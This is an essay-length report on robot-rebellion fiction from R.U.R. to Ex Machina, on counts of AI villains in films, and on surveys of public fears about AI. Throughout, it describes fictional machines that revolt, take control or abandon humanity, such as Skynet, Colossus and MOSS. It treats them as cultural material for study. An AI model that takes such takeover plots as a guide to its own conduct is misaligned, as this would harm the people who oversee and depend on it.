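Stephen Cave and Dihal pointed out in their 2020 essay *The Whiteness of AI* that the machines are White even in uprisings plainly modelled on slave rebellions. They argue, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers say the whiteness of AI in pop culture erases people* (2020), that White audiences can't imagine Black machines surpassing them, so they picture "superlatives of themselves", such as Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator or Alicia Vikander's Ava. The one recent exception they note, according to the University of Cambridge, is a few television series such as *Westworld*, whose hosts have a mix of skin tones.

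Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* is less sympathetic to the whole tradition, arguing that robot rebellions have long expressed White people's fear of slave revolts. That explanation fits stories told from the owners' side better than it fits *Blade Runner*. It is also in tension with the earlier explanation, which treats the rebel as an improved master rather than a feared slave. Both could apply to *Blade Runner*. The film borrows the plot of slavery but leaves out the people whose history it was, which may have made Batty easier for a White audience to forgive.

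Gender matters as much in the recent stories. The false Maria in *Metropolis* is a danger, and the crowd burns her. Ava, Iris, Dolores and Maeve are also artificial women whom men made or bought for their own use, but they are portrayed sympathetically. In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), Park replied to Cave and Dihal that race in these portrayals has to be read together with gender, and that more diverse casting would not be enough to fix the portrayals.

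*Ex Machina* supports Park's argument. Kyoko, a robot who looks like a young Japanese woman, serves the food, sleeps with Nathan and dies helping Ava, who then covers herself with skin from another robot that looks Asian. The film has robots of several races, but only the White one is developed as a character and escapes. Replying to Park, Cave and Dihal say that White culture lets people of colour represent only a part of humanity. They also concede that stories about AI often explore subjects that have nothing to do with technology, such as motherhood.

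Stories that sympathize with a robot woman can still present a narrow idea of women. In the same collection as Dihal's chapter, Kate Devlin and Olivia Belton argue that fictional female robots and real products have together kept expectations of womanhood harmfully narrow, according to Henrickson's review. Iris breaks free of Josh, but for the first half of the film she is pretty and devoted because a company designed her that way, and the film depends on the audience enjoying this before they object to it.

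### What a slave story can say about a computer

In a line that Henrickson quotes, Dihal says that the uprising story is "not about the technology itself" but about much older accounts of people used as tools. Rajendra Chitnis, who teaches Czech literature at Oxford, makes a similar point about *R.U.R.* in the university's *Reimagined Czech classic launches Schwarzman Theatre* (2026), where he writes that Čapek cared more about how people dehumanise workers, colonial subjects and slaves than about machines that might replace them. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) is more cautious, saying that stories about AI are often "not only about AI". That seems to fit *R.U.R.* better, since much of the first act is about the price of a Robot and the ruin of human workers.

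If the stories are mainly about people, they are weak evidence about computers. Every reader understands why a slave wants freedom, but a computer's wish for it needs a lot of explanation. Films rarely explain it, because a human actor plays the machine and the audience assumes it wants what a person would want.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has pressed this objection for years. She told Molinsky that in the 1990s, visitors told her it would be unethical to unplug a robot torso at MIT, although it did not work and was not plugged in. In *Clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), she says that *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* are about modified clones, which she would not call robots. Because people choose what to build, she thinks they should not build anything to which they would owe a person's rights. She regrets the title of her best-known chapter on the subject, *Robots Should Be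 Slaves*. She meant that robots are property, but readers took her to mean that mistreating persons would be fine.

Bryson is right about the clones, but *R.U.R.* is closer to her argument than she allows. Young Rossum did more or less what she recommends and designed a worker that nobody could owe anything to. Helena still took Robot's Cramp for a sign of a soul, and Gall later began, at her request, to put back what Rossum had taken out, so Bryson's rule depends on every later engineer following it.

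Hampton answers that the allegory matters even if no machine ever feels anything, because people who get used to commanding a human-looking slave may change for the worse. *Robot Rights?* (2020), which argues against giving robots rights, likewise says that the only possible victims of robot slavery are the person who becomes a slave owner and perhaps the society around them. It says that robot rights exist only in fiction and that human welfare deserves the attention. Neither Hampton nor the paper offers evidence that owning a robot makes people crueller, so this is only a plausible worry.

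The fiction has at least given philosophers something to argue about. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that some of the earliest academic papers on what people might owe to machines, from 1964 onwards, presented the question against a background of science fiction. It also quotes the scholar Seo-Young Chu's remark that the notion of robot rights is as old as the word "robot", because Helena's Humanity League was already demanding them in *R.U.R.*

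### Helena on film

Two new versions of *R.U.R.* have brought Helena back. Ella Road's play *Robota*, which the theatre company Headlong staged in Oxford in July 2026, turns the story towards AI and a love triangle. Road used a literal translation by Chitnis, who thought her Helen owed something to one of his students. The student had seen Čapek's Helena as a climate activist rebelling against her own privileged background. The robots acquire emotions, free will and the power to reproduce, according to WhatsOnStage's *Headlong’s Robota*, and the play still ends in apocalypse.

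The other is a musical comedy film by Alex Proyas, who directed *I, Robot* (2004). He announced it in August 2023 and began shooting in October 2024. In November 2026 it was still in post-production and Proyas had taken over another film, according to GeekTyrant's *Alex Proyas Takes Over Directing AI-Enabled Historical Epic CORTÉS Starring Antonio Banderas*.

Proyas described his *R.U.R.* to Anderson in *Alex Proyas • DARK CITY* as a *Dr. Strangelove* for the AI generation, a reference to Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. He takes the play to be a satire on capitalism with a Marxist worldview. Čapek might have disputed the Marxist reading, since he published an essay in 1924 on why he was not a communist.

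In the synopsis in Screen Australia's *Upcoming Production Report*, a young woman visits the factory to free the robots "from capitalist exploitation, with catastrophic results". Her cause sounds just and her action disastrous, but the one-sentence synopsis doesn't show whether the film will blame her or the company. Čapek didn't quite blame either. His Helena's wish for more human Robots gives the revolt its leaders, but it also produces Primus and the second Helena, whom the synopsis doesn't mention.

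## How common is the rebellion story, and does it differ between countries?

People who have counted find a villainous or threatening AI in about half of the films that feature an AI, or somewhat fewer. The common belief in the title of *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025), a short video from the German broadcaster DW, is therefore exaggerated. These counts also don't measure rebellion exactly, because a villainous or threatening AI is not always a rebel.

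### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what people imagine AI doing into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

The first pair is immortality and inhumanity. AI might help people live much longer, but someone who replaces enough of their body or mind with machinery may stop being the same person. The second is ease and obsolescence, since people are no longer needed if machines do all the work. The third is gratification and alienation, because people who can get everything they want from an artificial friend or lover may lose interest in one another. The last is dominance and uprising. AI can give its owners power over other people, but it may turn that power against its owners.

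According to Cave and Dihal, whether people get what they hope for from AI or what they fear depends on whether they control it. But getting more of what they hope for usually means giving the machine more tasks or more strength. A stronger robot army, for example, gives a government more dominance but also makes an uprising harder to survive.

*R.U.R.* contains two of these pairs. Domin promises people a life of ease, but they become obsolete. Governments buy Robot soldiers to dominate one another, and the soldiers join the uprising. Williamson's humanoids make people obsolete but never rise up.

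Control explains uprising better than it explains obsolescence. Cinema owners kept full control of the recorded sound that put American musicians out of work.

Cave and Dihal classify uprising as one of four fears, but they didn't count stories, so their scheme doesn't show how common the uprising plot is. The fiction they cite is mostly in English, with a few exceptions such as *R.U.R.* and an ancient Greek epic. In *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan asked a representative sample of people in Britain about eight such hopes and fears.

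### A hundred and fifteen fictional AIs

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, took a more statistical approach. They worked with critics and a writer from Japan's main association of science fiction authors, who chose 115 AIs and robots from works published between 1912 and 2019. The oldest is a cyborg in a story by Jaroslav Hašek, another Czech, published eight years before *R.U.R.* Two experts scored each machine in steps from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, learning and human shape. Osawa and colleagues then used a clustering method to group machines with similar scores.

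They found four types. The largest, 46 of the 115, is human-like characters, whose most common job is housework. Another 26 are "buddies", such as HAL, which are built into vehicles or equipment and work alongside people. "Infrastructure" AIs, such as Skynet, account for 25 and run networks and buildings. The remaining 18 are simple machines that mostly can't learn.

Of these types, simple machines often do damage because they are inflexible, and some buddies go out of control when human orders put them in a dilemma. But Osawa and colleagues didn't count rebellions, and their friendliness scores are a poor substitute for a count. Human-like characters averaged 0.84, infrastructure 0.82, simple machines 0.58 and buddies 0.56, and these differences were not statistically significant. Skynet belongs to one of the two highest-scoring groups. A friendly machine can also take over, as in "With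 Folded Hands".

The experts' selection method matters even more, because they looked for variety and kept only the original when several machines were alike. Asimov complained about the endless imitations of *R.U.R.*, and this rule would remove nearly all of them. The sample is therefore a good guide to the variety of AI in fiction but a poor guide to which kind is most common. *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, the University of Tsukuba's summary of a newer study of films, animation, literature and games, also describes a range of roles, from simple tools to equal partners and machines with their own goals, without counting how often each appears.

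### Counting films

Films are easier to count. Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorted 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 by their central plot. According to Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, AI endangers a whole society in 15 of them and individuals in another 14. In 21 films, an AI has to get free of people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. Another 20 are about love, friendship or parenthood between people and machines, and the love affairs all fail. (These figures leave one film unaccounted for.)

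So roughly two in five films are mainly about a threat, and only roughly one in five is about a threat to everyone. Some of the liberation films may also include a rebellion that the audience is meant to support. Hammele found that films increasingly mixed these plots after 2010.

She considered only Western films and defined AI narrowly, leaving out cyborgs, robots from alien planets and other kinds of artificial being. This definition probably excludes the replicants of *Blade Runner*, who are made of flesh, and the helpful droids of *Star Wars*. It might also exclude a film of *R.U.R.* that kept Čapek's Robots as he wrote them.

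*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from Stat Significant, a newsletter about data and popular culture, used a much larger sample. It trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia and pick out those with an AI character. Nearly 15 per cent of this decade's mainstream films have one. The AI is a villain about half the time, and that share has stayed roughly the same for seventy years. The article gives no figure for how often the model sorted films correctly, so "about half" is only a rough estimate. The villains also include machines that are only following orders, like the killer robot in the first *Terminator* film.

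Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, analysed words instead of characters. They found 113 films in the database IMDb and fed 565 pages of plot synopses into a program that groups passages by their vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", has 27 per cent of the passages the program could classify. Its typical words include "shoot", "gun" and "run", and much of it comes from the *Terminator* films. The next largest, "support", has 22 per cent and is full of ships, battles and planets because it comes mainly from *Star Wars*.

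These percentages are shares of text, not of films, so a long car chase counts for more than a brief betrayal. They also miss many rebellions. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* falls into a group about presidents and governments, and *The Matrix* into one about telephones and questions. *Blade Runner* appears in two groups, neither of them "antagonist". *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) has a similar problem because it counts moments rather than works. It covers 13,058 moments from 783 works, about seventeen each, so a single violent film could supply many bad decisions.

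Choosing films for their fame can distort the answer further. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* covers nine films, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, and finds that rebellious AIs tend to be independent, generally intelligent and surrounded by violence. That may be true of the hits, but nine films can't represent hundreds of less famous ones. R2-D2 and C-3PO, which don't rebel, are as famous as any robots in cinema, but people who argue about the dangers of AI have little reason to mention them. That may be part of why rebellious robots seem so common.

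### Is Japan different?

The differences between Japanese and Western robot stories, and between Japanese and Western attitudes to robots, are less certain than they seem. A popular theory holds that Japanese people like robots because they grew up with Astro Boy, while Westerners fear them because they grew up with Frankenstein's creature and the Terminator.

The rebellion story came to Japan early, when *R.U.R.* reached Tokyo only a year after London. The best early evidence that Japanese tastes differed is Gakutensoku, Nishimura Makoto's gentle robot of 1928. But Nishimura was one man, and he was arguing against a view of robots that other Japanese writers had adopted.

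Osamu Tezuka, Japan's best-loved robot artist, drew both friendly robots and rebellious ones. Astro Boy, or Atom in Japanese, is the hero of a comic he began in 1952. A scientist builds Atom to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus on realising that a robot boy will never grow. A kinder professor rescues him, and he goes on to protect people from danger. Yet people in the comic often treat robots badly, and in a 1960s storyline a robot called the Blue Knight leads a revolt that Atom joins. Tezuka had already shown robot slaves rising against their masters in his 1949 comic *Metropolis*.

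The study by Osawa and colleagues doesn't settle whether the rebellion story differs between Japan and the United States. It includes 55 works from Japan and 52 from the United States, but the researchers didn't compare the two countries' friendliness scores, and they put Atom in the same group as Asimov's robots. Japanese experts also chose all the works, so the American ones are those they consider important. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect a Japanese background.

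### Soviet and Chinese versions

Political circumstances could alter the story as much as national character could. Aleksei Tolstoy admitted that he took the theme of his *Revolt of the Machines* from Čapek, but he put more emphasis on the class struggle. The 1935 Soviet film with "R.U.R." on its robots' chests dropped the robots' rebellion. An engineer invents the robots to make workers' lives easier, the authorities send them against strikers, and the strikers learn to operate them. The robots have no will of their own, and only the human workers have the right to revolt. The film is much better evidence of what Soviet cinema could show in 1935 than of whether Russians were afraid of robots.

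In the Chinese writer Xia Jia's short story "Goodnight, Melancholy", a depressed woman has two robot companions. Her story alternates with imagined conversations between the mathematician Alan Turing and a machine he has built. The machines provide conversation, and none of them revolt. But *The Wandering Earth*, a hugely successful Chinese film of 2019, has a space-station computer called MOSS that looks and behaves rather like HAL. It decides that the Earth can't be saved and prepares to leave with a store of human embryos, until an astronaut sets fire to it. Citing only one of these works could make China seem either to love or to fear thinking machines.

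### What people tell researchers

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the claim about attitudes in a 2007 study of 467 people from seven countries. Their questionnaire measured negative feelings towards robots, such as unease about talking to them or about their effect on society. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the samples were not representative of their countries. Still, if the Japanese were simply fond of robots, that fondness should have been easy to find among students and Aibo enthusiasts.

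Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at an American and a Japanese university in 2009. Because people may say what they think is expected of them, the study also measured how quickly the staff could match humans and robots with pleasant words and with weapons. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons.

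Both studies are old, and they asked about robots when few people had used one. Recent surveys ask about AI and do find large regional differences. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited about products and services that use AI, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness are almost equal, and the same people often feel both.

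This falls short of confirming the old theory. An average for Asia is weak evidence about Japan in particular. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, but it also found no country where more than three in ten people were mainly excited. Americans came out as the most positive in 2007, yet North America is now among the nervous regions, which would be odd if inherited stories fixed a nation's attitudes. The questions and samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but the regional pattern doesn't look long-standing.

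### Why stories may not explain attitudes

Much of the world watches the same films. Peiro and colleagues cite a 69 per cent American share of the European film market, and Osawa and colleagues write that American science fiction strongly influences every country, including Japan. If viewers in Tokyo and Chicago have both seen *The Terminator* but feel differently about AI, the film alone can't explain the difference.

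Public opinion of AI can also change while the stories stay the same. Ipsos found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT, and little change since. By 2023, the share of AI villains measured by Stat Significant had been steady for decades. A product people could try seems to have changed opinion more in a year than any change in the films did.

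Other differences between countries could explain the survey results at least as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Southeast Asian countries are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People who expect the state to deal with dangerous machines have less reason to worry, regardless of the films they watch. People also have different things in mind when they answer. Pew found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya.

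If a country had both frightening stories about AI and a public that feared it, that would not show whether the stories caused the fear. Studios make films for the audiences they have, and a nervous audience may buy more tickets to see a machine go wrong. Asking people in several countries both what they have watched and what they fear would help. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) notes that little research has examined whether stories about AI influence different publics, and that studies of public opinion on AI weapons generally cover one public at a time.

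## What do people say they fear from AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and slightly more than half expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show this general unease, but they show less clearly what exactly people fear, because the ranking of fears changes with the question asked.

### More worried than excited

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

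*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" could mean having a person check a computer's decision about a loan, or keeping a machine like Colossus away from nuclear missiles.

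In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruit people at random, excluding the many polls whose respondents sign themselves up. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent chose good.

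Like Ipsos, Pew Research Center found a jump in concern between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 per cent. That share has hardly moved since, but other measures are still getting worse. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share who expect AI to be bad for the environment and for schools.

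"Concerned" is milder than "afraid". When YouGov (2026) asked Americans how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of words, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". Only 23 per cent chose "scared", the same share as "hopeful".

### Eight sentences from fiction

In a British survey published in 2019, Cave and Coughlan asked the public about the hopes and fears for AI found in fiction. They questioned 1,078 members of a market research panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They expressed each of the four hopes and four fears in Cave and Dihal's scheme in one sentence. People who had heard of AI then said whether they had come across each idea before, how concerned or excited it made them, and how likely they thought it was to come true. The results for the four fears were as follows.

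| Fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Every prospect except an easier life and a much longer one worried more people than it excited, even the hopes of a perfect artificial friend and stronger armed forces.

The survey's names for the fears are more dramatic than the sentences people read. The sentence for uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions no rebellion or violence. It fits both Skynet and the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which quietly run the economy. The sentence for obsolescence combined losing jobs to machines with losing relationships and social life, which Cave and Coughlan call an oversight. Nobody can tell how many of the 51 per cent were thinking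 of their work and how many of their social lives.

Cave and Coughlan also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter of them mentioned robots. Thirty-six wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy", and 14 mentioned fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

Nobody seems to have put the same eight sentences to the British public again, so changes since 2019 are hard to measure. In an earlier survey, the British Science Association found in 2016 that 60 per cent of respondents expected robots and AI to mean fewer jobs within ten years, and 36 per cent saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In a survey described in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), 66 per cent of British adults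 expected AI to add to unemployment. The two questions about jobs differ, but fear for jobs was widespread in Britain years before ChatGPT.

People's experience of AI has changed considerably since 2019, when 11 per cent of respondents to Cave and Coughlan's British survey had never heard of it. By June 2026, roughly a quarter of Americans were using chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People now worry about misinformation, privacy and electricity bills. The British survey could not have picked up these worries because its eight sentences came from stories and none covered those subjects.

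### Fears in people's own words

An open question avoids that problem, because people can give any answer they like. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. Pew asked them for their main reason, and New Space Economy (2025) gives the shares:

- 27 per cent said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves
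- 18 per cent mentioned inaccurate information
- 17 per cent mentioned a loss of human control
- 11 per cent mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking
- 9 per cent mentioned job losses

Loss of control therefore came third, almost level with misinformation and well ahead of jobs. These figures are shares of the 57 per cent, so only about one American adult in ten gave loss of control as the main reason. Some of those people may have been thinking of weak regulation rather than a takeover. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on responses from more than 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccuracy, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation.

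Pew's answers also date from before the warnings about rogue AI agents that came in 2026, so loss of control might rank higher now.

Inaccuracy may rank so high because people can see it for themselves. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, including one in which a user asks for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Most participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but they were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as in how a developer collected its data. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so they may know more about computers than the average American.

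People rank their fears differently when a poll names them. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 per cent said it hurts job creation. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 per cent about privacy, 79 per cent about children's development and 76 per cent about government surveillance. Far fewer, 41 per cent, were concerned about the end of the human race.

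These questions let people report any number of worries, whereas Pew's asked for one main reason. Privacy ranks near the top when pollsters mention it but isn't among the leading answers that people gave Pew unprompted, probably because most people worry about it but few consider it their main concern.

### What does a threat to survival mean?

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

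The bar for counting as concerned on this question is low. The words "could potentially" make it only about whether AI could end humanity, however unlikely that is, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild response to that possibility. Another poll that month found 63 per cent afraid that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

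Polls with stronger wording get lower numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In YouGov's poll, 41 per cent were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. That question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI, so at least as many people should have been concerned as in a poll about AI alone. Timing and sampling could also help explain the gap between YouGov's figure and Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac asked its question months later, after the warnings about rogue agents, and YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for, the kind Roser left out.

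None of these questions mentions a revolt. People who say yes may be imagining a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, generals who trust a faulty warning system, or a machine that wants to get rid of humanity. Quinnipiac's poll partly separates these fears: 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

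Fear of autonomous machines is also common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Many evidently fear both autonomous AI and the people who use AI, and think the people are the greater danger. An AI can also do harm on its own without rebelling, as the fictional computer Colossus did by following its instructions.

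People also distrust those in charge of AI. Three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the 2019 British survey, 62 per cent felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one respondent complained that "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

Fear of extinction also has little effect on what voters say matters most to them. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The "don't care" in Jain's title overstates this, because people can worry about AI and still vote on the price of food, especially if they expect no help from politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

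Worry that AI will end humanity seems to depend more on politics than it used to. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By September 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent.

### Work, decline and overthrow

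In *R.U.R.*, robots replace people at work, humanity declines, and the robots then violently overthrow it. Most Americans expect the first. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten said AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and 6 per cent said it will increase them.

People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 64 per cent of adults expected fewer jobs in the country. Among people with a job, 41 per cent expected fewer in their own industry, and 36 per cent were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

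Most people expect AI to cause job losses, but few of those who told Pew that AI was a high risk gave job losses as the main reason. Someone can be sure that AI will eliminate jobs and still think it would be worse if people forgot how to think or talk to one another.

That fear of human decline ranked first among the answers to Pew's open question, and it is fairly close to Alquist's disgust at people who no longer even reach for their food. But Čapek's humans decline because they have nothing left to do. Pew's respondents worried about relying on AI too much, which can happen even to people who still have plenty of work, such as a student who gets a chatbot to write every essay.

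Violent overthrow is the hardest of the three fears to find in the polls because pollsters seldom ask about it. Quinnipiac's 33 per cent is probably the closest measure. It leaves out everyone who fears machines but fears people more, and it includes people who expect an accident rather than a revolt.

Several of today's common fears have no equivalent in *R.U.R.* Nobody in the play worries about privacy or false information, and Domin promises that the Robots will make everything almost free. Many Americans, by contrast, worry about higher costs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent named blackouts and 21 per cent named job losses. The poll also asked whether people would accept a data centre in their area, which may have prompted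 them to think about electricity.

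## Do these stories make people more afraid of AI?

There is little evidence that stories about hostile machines make the general public more afraid of AI. Surveys that compare keen viewers of science fiction with other people give mixed results, and in one, the people who had seen the most robot films liked robots more. Fiction more clearly influences what people can imagine. When interviewers ask people to describe a terrible future with AI, many describe a film, although most of them don't expect it to come true.

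### How a story could change somebody's mind

According to cultivation theory, repeated exposure to the same media portrayals gradually shapes what people believe about the world. The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed the theory by studying television as a whole. He argued, for example, that people who watch a lot of television overestimate the danger of violence because television drama contains so much of it. Later researchers applied the theory to separate genres, since a person who watches mainly science fiction sees different things from one who watches mainly police dramas.

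If the theory holds for AI, people who have seen many robot rebellion stories should fear AI more than people who have seen few. But this depends on the stories portraying AI in a consistent way. Only about half of the AI characters in films are villains, so regular viewers also see many helpful robots, and years of viewing could make them either more or less afraid of AI.

Absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation, could work much faster. An absorbed viewer pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room. A viewer desperate for Bowman to get back into his spaceship is unlikely to object that a computer would never behave like HAL, so a single film might be enough to change an attitude.

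Most stories about killer robots are quite far-fetched, which may limit how much they affect people's fear of AI. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers used information from a story to answer questions about the real world. They relied on the story less when its setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary. People may keep what they learn from far-fetched stories apart from their beliefs about real life.

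Researchers usually test cultivation with surveys because they can't control how much science fiction people watch over many years. They can test the effect of a single story with an experiment by showing one group a film and another group something else.

### What keen viewers think of robots and AI

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. About half of the films had friendly robots and half had menacing ones. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The researchers recruited 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and 155 online.

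People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The number of films seen therefore accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Three films with friendly robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were each associated with slightly more positive attitudes. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001* made no significant difference.

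Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report a larger American survey, about AI itself, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. To measure support for AI, they asked whether people favoured developing it, spending public money on research into it, and banning it altogether, then combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

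Overall, keen viewers of science fiction were not significantly more or less supportive of AI than other people in March, and their support did not change differently over the following six months. People who regularly followed technology news became more supportive, by about a third of a point compared with people who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the news coverage, which at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger.

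Science fiction did make a difference in combination with other habits. The table shows the support that the statistical model predicts for the second interview.

| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

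Science fiction fans were more supportive than other people among those who followed technology news closely, but much less supportive among those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news made menacing films look exaggerated, while conversation had the opposite effect because a frightening machine is more fun to talk about than a helpful one. This is plausible, but they didn't record what anybody said. Also, adding the combinations of fandom with news use and with conversation to the model explained only a small part of the differences in people's support, less than one extra percentage point.

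Respondents to the same survey said what first came to mind about AI. Eleven per cent named science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films, and 13 per cent mentioned some danger, such as surveillance, lost jobs or machines taking over. People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to name a film, but no more likely to mention a danger. People who named a film were no more opposed to AI than those who didn't, and some apparently wanted the government to spend more on it.

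### People choose what they watch

These surveys are hard to interpret because people who like technology probably watch more films about it. A survey could therefore find that film-goers like robots even if no film had changed anyone's mind, or even if every film had made its viewers slightly more afraid, as long as film-goers had started out much more positive than everyone else. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. They also didn't ask how recently people had seen a film or whether they had finished it.

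The bias could be large. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in many countries, found that the most consistent predictor of a favourable view was a general belief in the benefits of science and technology. If that belief also draws people to science fiction, it could easily produce a correlation as weak as −0.28 even if the films had no effect. The bias can also run the other way, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy stories that confirm their distrust.

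Questioning the same people twice removes part of the problem, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. Brewer and colleagues did this, and also accounted for differences in education, politics and respect for scientific authority. But six months is a short time to test a theory about a lifetime of viewing. If seeing *Terminator 2* as a child made someone afraid of AI, they would already have been afraid at the first interview.

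### The phrase "killer robots"

An experiment avoids the problem of choice by assigning treatments at random. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, ran one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. They published it in 2018 and summarized it for the political science website Good Authority. Opponents of these weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters complain that the phrase draws on popular films to frighten the public.

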